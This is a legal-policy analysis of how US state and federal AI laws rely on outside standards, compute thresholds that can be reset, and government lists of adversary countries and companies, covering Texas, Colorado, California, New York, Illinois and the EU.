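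The 2024 act referred to the federal health privacy statute and its regulations "as both may be amended from time to time". The 2026 act exempts organisations covered by the same statute and regulations but omits those words, although it keeps "as amended" for a Federal Trade Commission rule on identity theft. A lawyer could argue that the health exemption now follows the federal rules as they stood in 2026. The argument may well fail, but the drafters could have avoided it by adding "as amended" to the health exemption too.

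### The Texas defence, read closely

Fryc gives the usual summary of the Texas act, which is that a company has a defence if it complies with NIST's framework or another recognised one. The code chapter itself, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), gives much less. Under section 552.105(e), a defendant escapes liability if another person used its AI system in a prohibited way, or if the defendant discovers the violation by one of four routes:

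- feedback from a developer, a deployer or any "other person who believes a violation has occurred";
- testing, including red-team testing;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

Only the internal review depends on NIST. A company can have a defence without following the Profile if its red team finds the violation or a customer complains about it. Following the Profile gives no defence under the clause if the company never finds the violation. Defendants may argue that the attorney general is an "other person", so that the state's own accusation counts as feedback. A court would probably reject this argument because it would give every defendant a defence, but the wording leaves room for it.

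The clause also fits poorly with the rest of the act. Many of the act's prohibitions cover only deliberate conduct, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It is hard to see how a company could discover its own intent, although a large company might discover that one of its teams had such an intent. Colorado's defence required the company to cure what it found, but the Texas clause does not. Read literally, it protects a company that found a violation in January and did nothing about it until the state sued in June.

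The Texas act also gives companies a chance to cure violations. The attorney general, who alone can sue under the act, must send written notice and wait 60 days before suing. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how, and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. A company that does not cure faces a civil penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that a court finds uncurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues. A company facing a curable violation would do better to fix it than to argue over whether it "substantially" complied with a NIST guide. The compliance defence is therefore most useful for uncurable violations, where the smallest penalty is $80,000.

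Unlike Colorado's, the Texas act doesn't allocate the burden of proving the defence. A court would probably place it on the defendant, who knows how its own review worked. The Texas act also presumes that everyone used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", whether or not they follow any standard. Nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care, so the presumption looks like a leftover from a different draft.

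The Texas phrase "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" is open. Colorado accepted an unnamed framework only if it was at least as strict as the act. Texas has no such test, no list of accepted frameworks, and no official to keep one. ISO 42001 surely qualifies. The clause names only the NIST AI RMF's companion for generative AI, but the RMF itself presumably qualifies under this phrase too. A framework that an industry association wrote last year and a dozen large companies have adopted might also qualify.

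The words "most recent version" apply only to the NIST Profile, so a company could perhaps rely on an old edition of some other framework. If NIST replaced the July 2024 Profile, a company might even claim that the old Profile was still a nationally recognised framework, although the word "another" weakens that claim. Like Ohio's list of frameworks, the open wording gives companies an alternative if they find NIST's next edition unworkable. But nobody will know whether a particular framework counts until a court rules on it.

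Fryc says that product-liability bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont follow the Texas approach, but they offer much broader protection. The Texas defence applies only when the state sues, while the bills would protect developers from lawsuits by injured people. To qualify, developers would have to test their systems in line with industry best practice and give the attorney general a data sheet. Deployers would face lighter conditions, centred on a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

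### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California leaves the choice of standards to the companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models exceed a compute threshold. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't name NIST or ISO, and it doesn't require companies to adopt any particular standard.

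The disclosure can still turn a voluntary standard into a binding one. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the attorney general can bring. If a company publishes a promise to follow the NIST AI RMF when it tests for dangerous capabilities, that part of the RMF becomes enforceable against that company alone. If it promises to follow the *current* AI RMF, each new edition binds it automatically. Otherwise a new edition has no legal effect until the company adopts it. The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so outsiders can see which standards it has stopped using.

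In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But the approach gives companies an incentive to promise little, because they are penalised for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. Under Colorado's original act, the attorney general could have argued that a risk programme was unreasonable measured against NIST. California's attorney general has little basis for such an argument if the company did what it said it would do.

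New York's amended RAISE Act also requires developers to disclose how they "handle" outside standards, according to Fryc. Illinois copied the idea in SB 315, signed in July 2026. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that from 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a framework that covers their use of national and international standards. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of frontier models. If a company says it follows ISO 42001, an auditor can ask to see the evidence, which the public cannot do in California.

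Some bills from the 2026 sessions go further and require companies to build outside standards into their plans instead of only describing their approach. Fryc lists examples from Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska. The bills refer to national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" without naming a document. This avoids disputes about which edition applies, but it leaves companies without a specific text to tell them what they have to do.

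### Federal texts that can replace a state duty

SB 53 also allows a federal text to replace a state requirement for companies that choose it. California normally requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Section 22757.13(h) to (j) sets out how a federal rule can replace the state requirement.

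The office may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal text must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to use the federal text, the act deems the developer to comply with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

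This is stronger than a presumption, because the state can't rebut it. It is also riskier for the developer, because failing to meet the federal text becomes a violation of the California act. The federal text may be only guidance, which isn't binding under federal law, but state law would make it binding on every developer that had opted in.

The California act's penalty clause may not cover every violation of a designated federal text. It lists particular failures by large developers, such as failing to report an incident. If a designated text also required companies to keep incident logs for five years, a developer that threw its logs away sooner would violate the act, but the penalty clause doesn't obviously cover that. A drafter who borrows this mechanism should make sure the penalties cover everything the borrowed text might require.

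If the federal text stops meeting the test, the office must revoke the designation, but the act sets no deadline. Developers that have opted in remain compliant until the office acts or they withdraw. A federal agency could therefore weaken its reporting rule, and developers could follow the weaker version until the office revoked the designation.

New York and Illinois have the same basic scheme of designation, declaration and deemed compliance, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. New York's scheme, like California's, covers only incident reporting. Illinois also lets a federal text replace the state's framework and audit requirements, so federal texts can stand in for much more of its law. The same firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois agency must post the equivalent federal texts on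 its website after consulting the attorney general, whereas the California office "may" designate them and has to adopt a regulation to do so. The Illinois process is faster and puts a firmer obligation on the agency to act, while California's is more formal and gives people more chance to object.

In September 2026 Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step in all three states, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law for them to designate. The firm suggests that the clauses are useful even before anyone invokes them, because a state law that already makes room for federal rules is less likely to be preempted for conflicting with a later federal statute.

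Under SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or if it made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. A company already subject to the EU requirements would avoid doing the work twice. Illinois would accept European requirements that its legislators have no part in writing, but only for developers that volunteer to follow them.

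### Who decides which frameworks count

Most of the laws and bills that accept "another recognised framework" don't say who decides which frameworks are recognised. Colorado's original act partly solved this by letting the attorney general designate further frameworks. New York's bill, S 1169, would do the same. Both also name a framework in the statute, so companies would still have one to follow if the attorney general never designated any.

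Letting an attorney general choose the qualifying frameworks is a problem because the official who enforces the law then also decides which defendants have a defence. Colorado's act left the choice to "the attorney general's discretion", with no criteria. It required the attorney general to publish any framework designated for the defence but not those designated for the risk programme, so in principle a deployer might have had to ask to learn of a new one. California's approach is better designed, because the legislature wrote the equivalence test and gave the choice to an emergency-management office, while the attorney general brings the cases. A Texas drafter could adopt that arrangement in a few lines and end the uncertainty about the word "recognized".

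### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Even in a state with a statutory defence, courts can still use an outside standard as evidence of reasonable care. The Texas defence applies only "in an action under this section", meaning a suit by the attorney general. Colorado's 2024 act limited its presumption and defence in the same way, and under its replacement, compliance is no defence to a breach of any other law. So a Texan injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence, and the company's lawyers could offer the NIST Profile to the jury only as evidence, not as a defence.

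The injured person has to prove that the company was careless, and a standard can help either side. The plaintiff's expert points to a recommended test that the company skipped, and the company's expert points to the ones it ran. No legislature has chosen an edition, so the lawyers argue about which one was current when the company acted. A guide that NIST publishes in 2027 is weak evidence about a decision made in 2026, but it may start to influence juries soon after it appears, with no grace period like Ohio's.

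In a strict liability case, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning, but not that the defendant was careless. Fryc expects courts to apply strict liability to harm from AI, and plaintiffs in the current chatbot cases are arguing for it. Most states also admit industry standards as evidence in strict liability cases, though a minority exclude them. Fryc thinks that following NIST or ISO standards can be "dispositive" in most such cases. That seems too hopeful for a text like the AI RMF, which describes how an organisation should manage risk and gives little guidance on whether a particular chatbot should have ended a conversation.

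Following a risk framework can also create evidence against a company. Fryc cites *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler*, a 2008 Tennessee case about punitive damages, in which the manufacturer had followed industry standards but knew of a remaining risk and neither warned of it nor fixed it. Companies that follow NIST's framework look for risks and track them, so a company that then leaves a serious risk alone has a dated record of what it knew. The Texas defence has the same side effect. To use it, a company must show that it discovered the violation, and later plaintiffs will want the review in which it did so as evidence.

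## Referring to a computing threshold that can be reset

A frontier AI law has to define which models it covers before it can impose a duty or offer a defence, and most of these laws use a compute threshold. California's is 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach it in less than twelve days.

A NIST guide changes when NIST revises it, but the effect of a computing threshold changes even if the number stays the same. Every year, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and the same number of operations produces a better model. A legislature that never updates its threshold can therefore end up regulating a different set of models from the one it had in mind. That is the argument for letting somebody reset the number, and lawmakers have made very different choices about who can.

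### Why laws count training operations

Lawmakers use training computation as a stand-in for what a model can do. Larger models trained on more data with more computation make fewer errors in predicting material they haven't seen, and the errors fall along a fairly smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities follow the curve less closely, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that the Institute for Law & AI republished. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the score jumped at about 2×10^22 operations of training computation. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that mark each answer simply right or wrong. Even if they are correct, the jumps still matter to regulators, because many of the dangers that worry them are also close to pass or fail.

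A computing threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Training runs of this size also cost so much that the threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that computation is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, so the threshold can fail to track risk if either proxy is poor. The article concludes that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers a closer look, and that it needs a way to be updated.

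### The lines and what lies above them

President Biden's 2023 order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest known training runs at the time had used about half that or less, so the threshold initially applied to no one. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. California put 10^26 into SB 53 in 2025. New York's RAISE Act originally added a second condition, a computing cost above $100 million, and also covered models made by "distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Amendments that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 removed both provisions, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's threshold is now identical to California's, according to Davis Polk's *New York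 joins California*, and Illinois uses the same number.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. California's threshold determines whether a model is a frontier model, while exceeding the EU's creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An outdated threshold does less damage in the EU, because officials can correct misclassifications one model at a time.

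Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. The first was GPT-4, from 2023. Developers often keep these figures private, so the counts rely on estimates. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. She reports Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In a separate forecast from April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

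Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. The objection is fair, but it is about the number of models, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller developers above the threshold mainly have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. If ten large companies train most of the 200 models, the burden grows far less than the number of models does.

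### Why the number could go up or down

More models cross a fixed threshold over time because developers keep using more computation to train them. Between 2010 and May 2024, the computation used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold set at the level of the most advanced models in one legislative session would be well below that level by the next.

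Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. The journal article cites research estimating that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling the computing budget every nine months. At that rate, the computation required would halve about 3.3 times in two and a half years, falling from 10^26 to 10^25. A developer could then match a 10^26 model from February 2025 with a 10^25 run in about August 2027, and California's law would not apply to the new model. The nine-month figure comes from older research, and a different rate would change the date considerably. The same reduction would take 20 months if the requirement halved every six months, and 40 months if it halved every twelve.

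The threshold is therefore too low for one purpose and too high for another. If a law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. If it is aimed at a fixed danger, such as a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 combines both aims. It defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident), but it directs the state to keep the definition of covered models focused on those "at the frontier". The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it may then need to pass another law.

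Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest that legislators state which purpose the threshold serves. A clause could require future updates to cover only models that are the most advanced in some domain, or only those that substantially raise the risk of a named harm. If the law doesn't state a purpose, the regulator makes that policy choice in what looks like a technical update.

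### What the number includes

Suppose a company uses 8×10^25 operations to pretrain a model on a broad body of text and other data, then 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Published estimates of training computation usually include only the final pretraining run, which would put the model below 10^26. SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so the total is 1.1×10^26 and the law covers the model.

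A model can therefore cross the threshold long after its first release. If the same company added 5×10^24 operations of further training each month, the model would cross in the fifth month without the company appearing to build a new one. Companies near the threshold need to keep a running total, because a compliance officer who waits for the next big launch will miss the date the model crosses.

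SB 53 is less clear about a company that modifies somebody else's model. A startup might download a model that took 2×10^26 operations to train and add a tiny amount of fine-tuning. The result is probably a frontier model, since the count includes the original run. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The startup has not, so the better reading is that it isn't a frontier developer. California's vetoed SB 1047 explicitly addressed this case, and would have covered a fine-tuned version only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a similar proportion, and generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original computation.

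The EU also counts more than California does, because its total can include the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. Two thresholds with the same number could therefore cover different models, so a drafter who copies a threshold should copy the counting rule with it.

### Who can change the number

| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold | If nobody acts |
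|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (revoked) | The Commerce Secretary, who could replace the whole technical test | 10^26 stays |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | 10^25 stays, but the Commission can designate single models |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027, for the computing numbers only | 10^26 stays |
| SB 53, California | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | 10^26 stays |
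| 2025 US export rule (withdrawn) | Nobody directly; the strongest public model moves the line | The line still moves |
| 2025 US Senate bill | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | 10^26 stays |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | The Commerce Department, by rule | 10^26 stays |

Article 51(3) gives the Commission the most complete power to reset a computing threshold of any law now in force. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of regulation that the Parliament and the Council of member states can each block, normally within three months. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, and the article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to act. The threshold was still 10^25 when Maldonado compared these laws, after Illinois had joined California and New York, so the Commission had not changed it despite nearly two years of growth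 in the number of models. Because developers can rebut the presumption, the Commission has less reason to hurry.

California leaves changes to its computing threshold to the legislature. Section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour computation over capability tests. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align its recommendations with a federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. This duty covers only the recommendations, so if Congress adopted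 a new number, SB 53's threshold would stay at 10^26 until the legislature passed a bill.

SB 1047's agency could have moved faster, but it could have changed only the computing numbers, not the $100 million cost floor. As computing gets cheaper, a 10^26 run will eventually cost less than $100 million. After that, the floor would have determined which models the law covered, whatever number the agency chose. Arnold and Bernardo overlook the agency's power to change the computing numbers when they write that the final draft had no updating beyond an inflation adjustment.

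An earlier version of SB 1047, from May 2024, had a threshold that no official needed to reset. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model whose training computation could be expected to give performance similar to that of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If the computation needed for a given performance halved every nine months, the second clause would have covered models trained with roughly 10^25 operations by the end of 2026. The law would have kept applying at the same level of danger as training became more efficient, but it would have led to arguments over what counts as similar performance.

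The export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 required a licence to send abroad the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted any closed model weaker than the best model whose weights were already public, on the reasoning that controlling a closed model achieves nothing if anyone can download a better one. Whoever published the strongest open model could therefore raise the effective threshold. A Chinese laboratory, for example, could have freed an American company's model from control by publishing the weights of a better one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, so it never became clear how officials would have decided which of two models was stronger.

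A relative threshold at least keeps the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a developer cannot tell whether its model is covered if its rivals keep the size of their largest runs secret, and a model can lose its coverage when somebody else trains a larger one, even if it is still dangerous. A relative threshold therefore suits disclosure duties better than safety duties.

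The 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal delegates the least power. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution goes through both chambers and to the president, as a bill does, so the Secretary could not change the definition alone.

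### How fast an agency can act

An agency that can reset a threshold still has to do so in time. In *Defining “Frontier AI”*, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) give agency estimates of how long a rule takes, which range from six months to more than four years, with averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every nine months, it would fall to a quarter of its starting level in 1.5 years and to about a twenty-fifth in 3.5 years.

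Congress can shorten the rulemaking process by setting deadlines or letting an agency take comments after a rule takes effect. Agencies can also skip steps for "good cause". One agency used that exception for decades to issue weekly limits on crop volumes because it could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead. Arnold and Bernardo argue that a predictable timetable addresses much of the concern about surprise changes, and they also want the legislature to specify the data an agency must consider.

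In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers kept passing the limit, and the Clinton administration repeatedly raised it. Quick updates were not enough once the unit itself stopped being a useful measure, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. An official who could reset only the number could not have fixed this. A threshold based on training operations could fail in the same way, and SB 1047 would have given its agency the power to reset only the number.

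### Distillation, computation at the time of use, and other objections

Besides her complaint about the count of models, Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the thresholds and gives several ways a small model can inherit a larger one's abilities. Distillation is the best known. A model trained with 3×10^26 operations could be used to train a smaller one with 2×10^25. California would treat the smaller model as an ordinary one, but it would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

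New York's first definition tried to close this gap. The New York State Senate text covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model above the compute and cost thresholds. It set no minimum size, so it would have included a distilled model small enough to run on a phone. It would have missed a second model distilled from that one, because the clause reached only models distilled directly from one above the thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo offer a better approach, which depends on the type of duty. Where a duty mostly creates paperwork, one filing can cover a whole family of similar models, but a rule against a specific danger may have to extend to the distilled versions too.

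Newer reasoning models raise a different difficulty because they use much of their computation to answer each question. The training total doesn't include that computation, so two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo reply that training still matters, because when two models use the same amount of computation to answer a question, the one with more training tends to do better. They concede that a threshold based only on training could miss models that rely heavily on computation during use. More broadly, they argue that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, including a speed limit, and that developers can at least tell which side of this one they are on.

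### Defining models by what they can do, or by who makes them

A law could define the models it covers by their abilities instead of by training compute. A July 2026 bill from U.S. Senator Mark Warner defines a frontier model as one that shows, or that someone could modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. The wording closely follows the general definition in the 2023 order, though the bill also covers a system that combines several models. A definition like this doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But a developer can't be sure whether it applies until the model exists, and good tests of dangerous abilities are hard to build. This kind of definition would suit a check before release better than a duty that begins when training does.

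Arnold and Bernardo would use computation as the first filter and then test capabilities, which is close to what the EU does. *Legal Considerations* discusses another possibility, based on chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals, and any substance not on it counts as new and needs a licence. Regulators could similarly remove a type of model from the frontier category once they understood it. Someone would still have to decide when two models are alike enough to count as the same type. Van Arsdale and Frazier point to generic drug approval, where a manufacturer gets a lighter review by showing that its product is similar to an approved one.

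Other lawmakers have based their thresholds on a company's finances. New York's amendment replaced a compute-based test for "large" developers with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to audit, but a revenue test misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing. A spending test would include that laboratory. It would also hold up better over time in one respect, because a company that trains a strong model cheaply may still spend heavily on research. But inflation and falling prices would make the threshold outdated, as they do any sum of money in a statute.

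Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to give the whole task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would consult industry, write a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks, and update it regularly. She argues that this would keep state and federal definitions from diverging. It would if state laws referred to CAISI's definition and kept doing so, but each state would then be letting a federal office decide which companies its law covers. CAISI would also need enough staff to do the work.

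### The federal bills and New York's second act

Federal plans have moved away from CAISI. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, used the 10^26 line and the $500 million revenue test and would have given CAISI a permanent place in law. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill from the same effort, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of more than 10^26 operations that the Commerce Department could adjust by rule. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the large company tier starts at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in qualifying spending, and the very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in qualifying spending.

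The FRONTIER Act gives nearly all of this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and never mentions CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, while the new bill does little more than define the Under Secretary's post. The power to adjust the threshold by rule is of little use without people who can work out what the new number should be. The post's author doubts that CAISI would do much better, given its recent departures.

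The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), in a record from September, lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. If the FRONTIER Act did pass, a Commerce Department rule could change what California's own department must recommend each year, though the state legislature could still reject the recommendation.

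People also still disagree about where to set the threshold. In October the investor David Sacks attacked another draft, which he says Anthropic wrote, for setting it at 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point if the threshold is the only test and never changes. A lower threshold combined with a spending test or a right of rebuttal would cover efficient models without covering every startup.

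In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, partly to reach well-funded companies that have no public product yet. State-licensed independent examiners would check their safety work. The bill would also let a state office limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. This would go beyond adjusting the threshold at which duties begin. The legislature's two-year term ends in December, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

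## Referring to government lists of adversary countries and companies

A designation list names the countries and companies it covers, unlike a compute threshold, which applies to any developer that crosses it. The US government keeps several such lists for different purposes, and they don't match. The Commerce Department counts Cuba as a foreign adversary, for example, but Congress left it out of its list for military purchasing. Two state laws that ban "adversary" AI may therefore cover different countries or companies if they refer to different lists.

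### Five federal lists

| List | Who decides | Test | How a name comes off | What a listed party can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's foreign adversaries, 15 CFR 791.4 | The Commerce Secretary | A long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct harmful to US security | The Secretary amends the list | Nothing in the rule itself |
| Covered nations, 10 U.S.C. 4872 | Congress | None; the statute names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | Congress amends the statute | Lobby Congress, or bring a constitutional claim |
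| Chinese military companies, section 1260H | The Pentagon | Ties to Chinese military or security bodies, or a contribution to China's defence industry | The Pentagon deletes it | Sue in federal court after the listing |
| Entity List | A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury | Reasonable cause to believe that the party threatens US security or foreign policy interests | The committee votes unanimously | Ask the committee; export law rules out most court review |
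| FCC Covered List | The Federal Communications Commission, on other bodies' findings | A security agency, Commerce or Congress has found an unacceptable risk | The body that made the finding reverses it | Sue in a federal appeals court |

The Commerce list supports the department's reviews of technology transactions under a 2019 executive order. eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* lists six: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The Secretary of Commerce can change the list without notice or public comment, and changes take effect as soon as they appear in the Federal Register. The determination applies "solely for the purposes of" that order and the related rules. The Justice Department keeps a similar list for its own rules. eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* sets nearly the same test, but the Attorney General decides,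 with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Commerce.

The definition of "covered nations" comes from a ban on buying certain magnets and metals for the military. Congress reused the definition in its 2024 act on TikTok.

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A company can be listed for an indirect affiliation with the Chinese military. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026) explain in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* that the section itself attached no immediate consequences to a listing. Congress added consequences in later acts that refer to the list.

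The last two lists fit a ban on foreign AI less well. The Entity List restricts exports to a company but doesn't restrict buying the company's products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), the Commerce office that publishes it, describes a fairly demanding test for adding a party, which requires "specific and articulable facts" about each one. The Covered List contains communications equipment that the FCC will no longer approve for sale. In December 2025 the FCC added drones made in any foreign country, and later exempted some. A state that had tied its purchasing rules to the list to keep out Chinese cameras could have been barred from buying a French drone.

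### How AI laws refer to the lists

In April 2025 Kansas banned "artificial intelligence platforms of concern" from state devices and networks. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025) defines these as the Chinese company DeepSeek's model and any AI model "controlled, directly or indirectly, by a country of concern". It lists six such countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Federal officials cannot alter this list, and adding a country would take a vote of the legislature. The act's next section, on genetic sequencers, has a different list of "foreign adversaries", which includes Syria and names "the Venezuelan regime of Nicolas Maduro" instead of Venezuela. The governor can add others to this second list.

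The Georgia General Assembly's *HB 113* (2025) restricts state purchases of goods from a "foreign country of concern", meaning one whose government "is designated as a foreign adversary" by the Commerce Secretary "pursuant to 15 C.F.R. Section 791.4". The clause gives no date for the Commerce list, and it omits "as amended", which would have made clear that later changes to the list apply. I expect a court would apply them anyway, because the clause uses the present tense and a state technology agency must keep an "up-to-date list" of the goods concerned. The act covers goods in general. A separate Georgia bill against Chinese AI on state equipment died in April 2026, according to BillTrack50's *GA SB104* (2025).

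More states may adopt Georgia's wording. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, offers *An Act Restraining State and Local Governmental Use*, which bans AI tools from foreign adversaries "as designated in 15 CFR 791.4". A legislature that adopts the bill as written will also have to wait for a court to decide whether later changes to the list apply.

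Oregon names companies instead of countries. Its ban, in force since January 2026, covers AI "developed or owned by a covered vendor". The Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to HB 3936* (2025) lists six vendors: Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, Kaspersky Lab, Tencent and ZTE. DeepSeek isn't one of them, but the state's chief information officer can add vendors by rule, using published criteria. According to the abstract in Plural Policy's *HB 3936* (2025), the bill originally covered AI from any company incorporated abroad, which would have banned Canadian and French AI as well as Chinese.

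New York combines a federal reference with a state list. State agencies may not buy technology that section 889 of the 2018 defence authorisation act bars from federal purchasing, and the state's chief information officer also maintains a list of restricted technologies. StateScoop reported that agencies can get a waiver when no secure alternative is available at a reasonable price. New York's approach takes more staff than Georgia's, but it also requires a reason for each item on the state list, as Public.Law's *N.Y. State Finance Law Section 163-E* shows.

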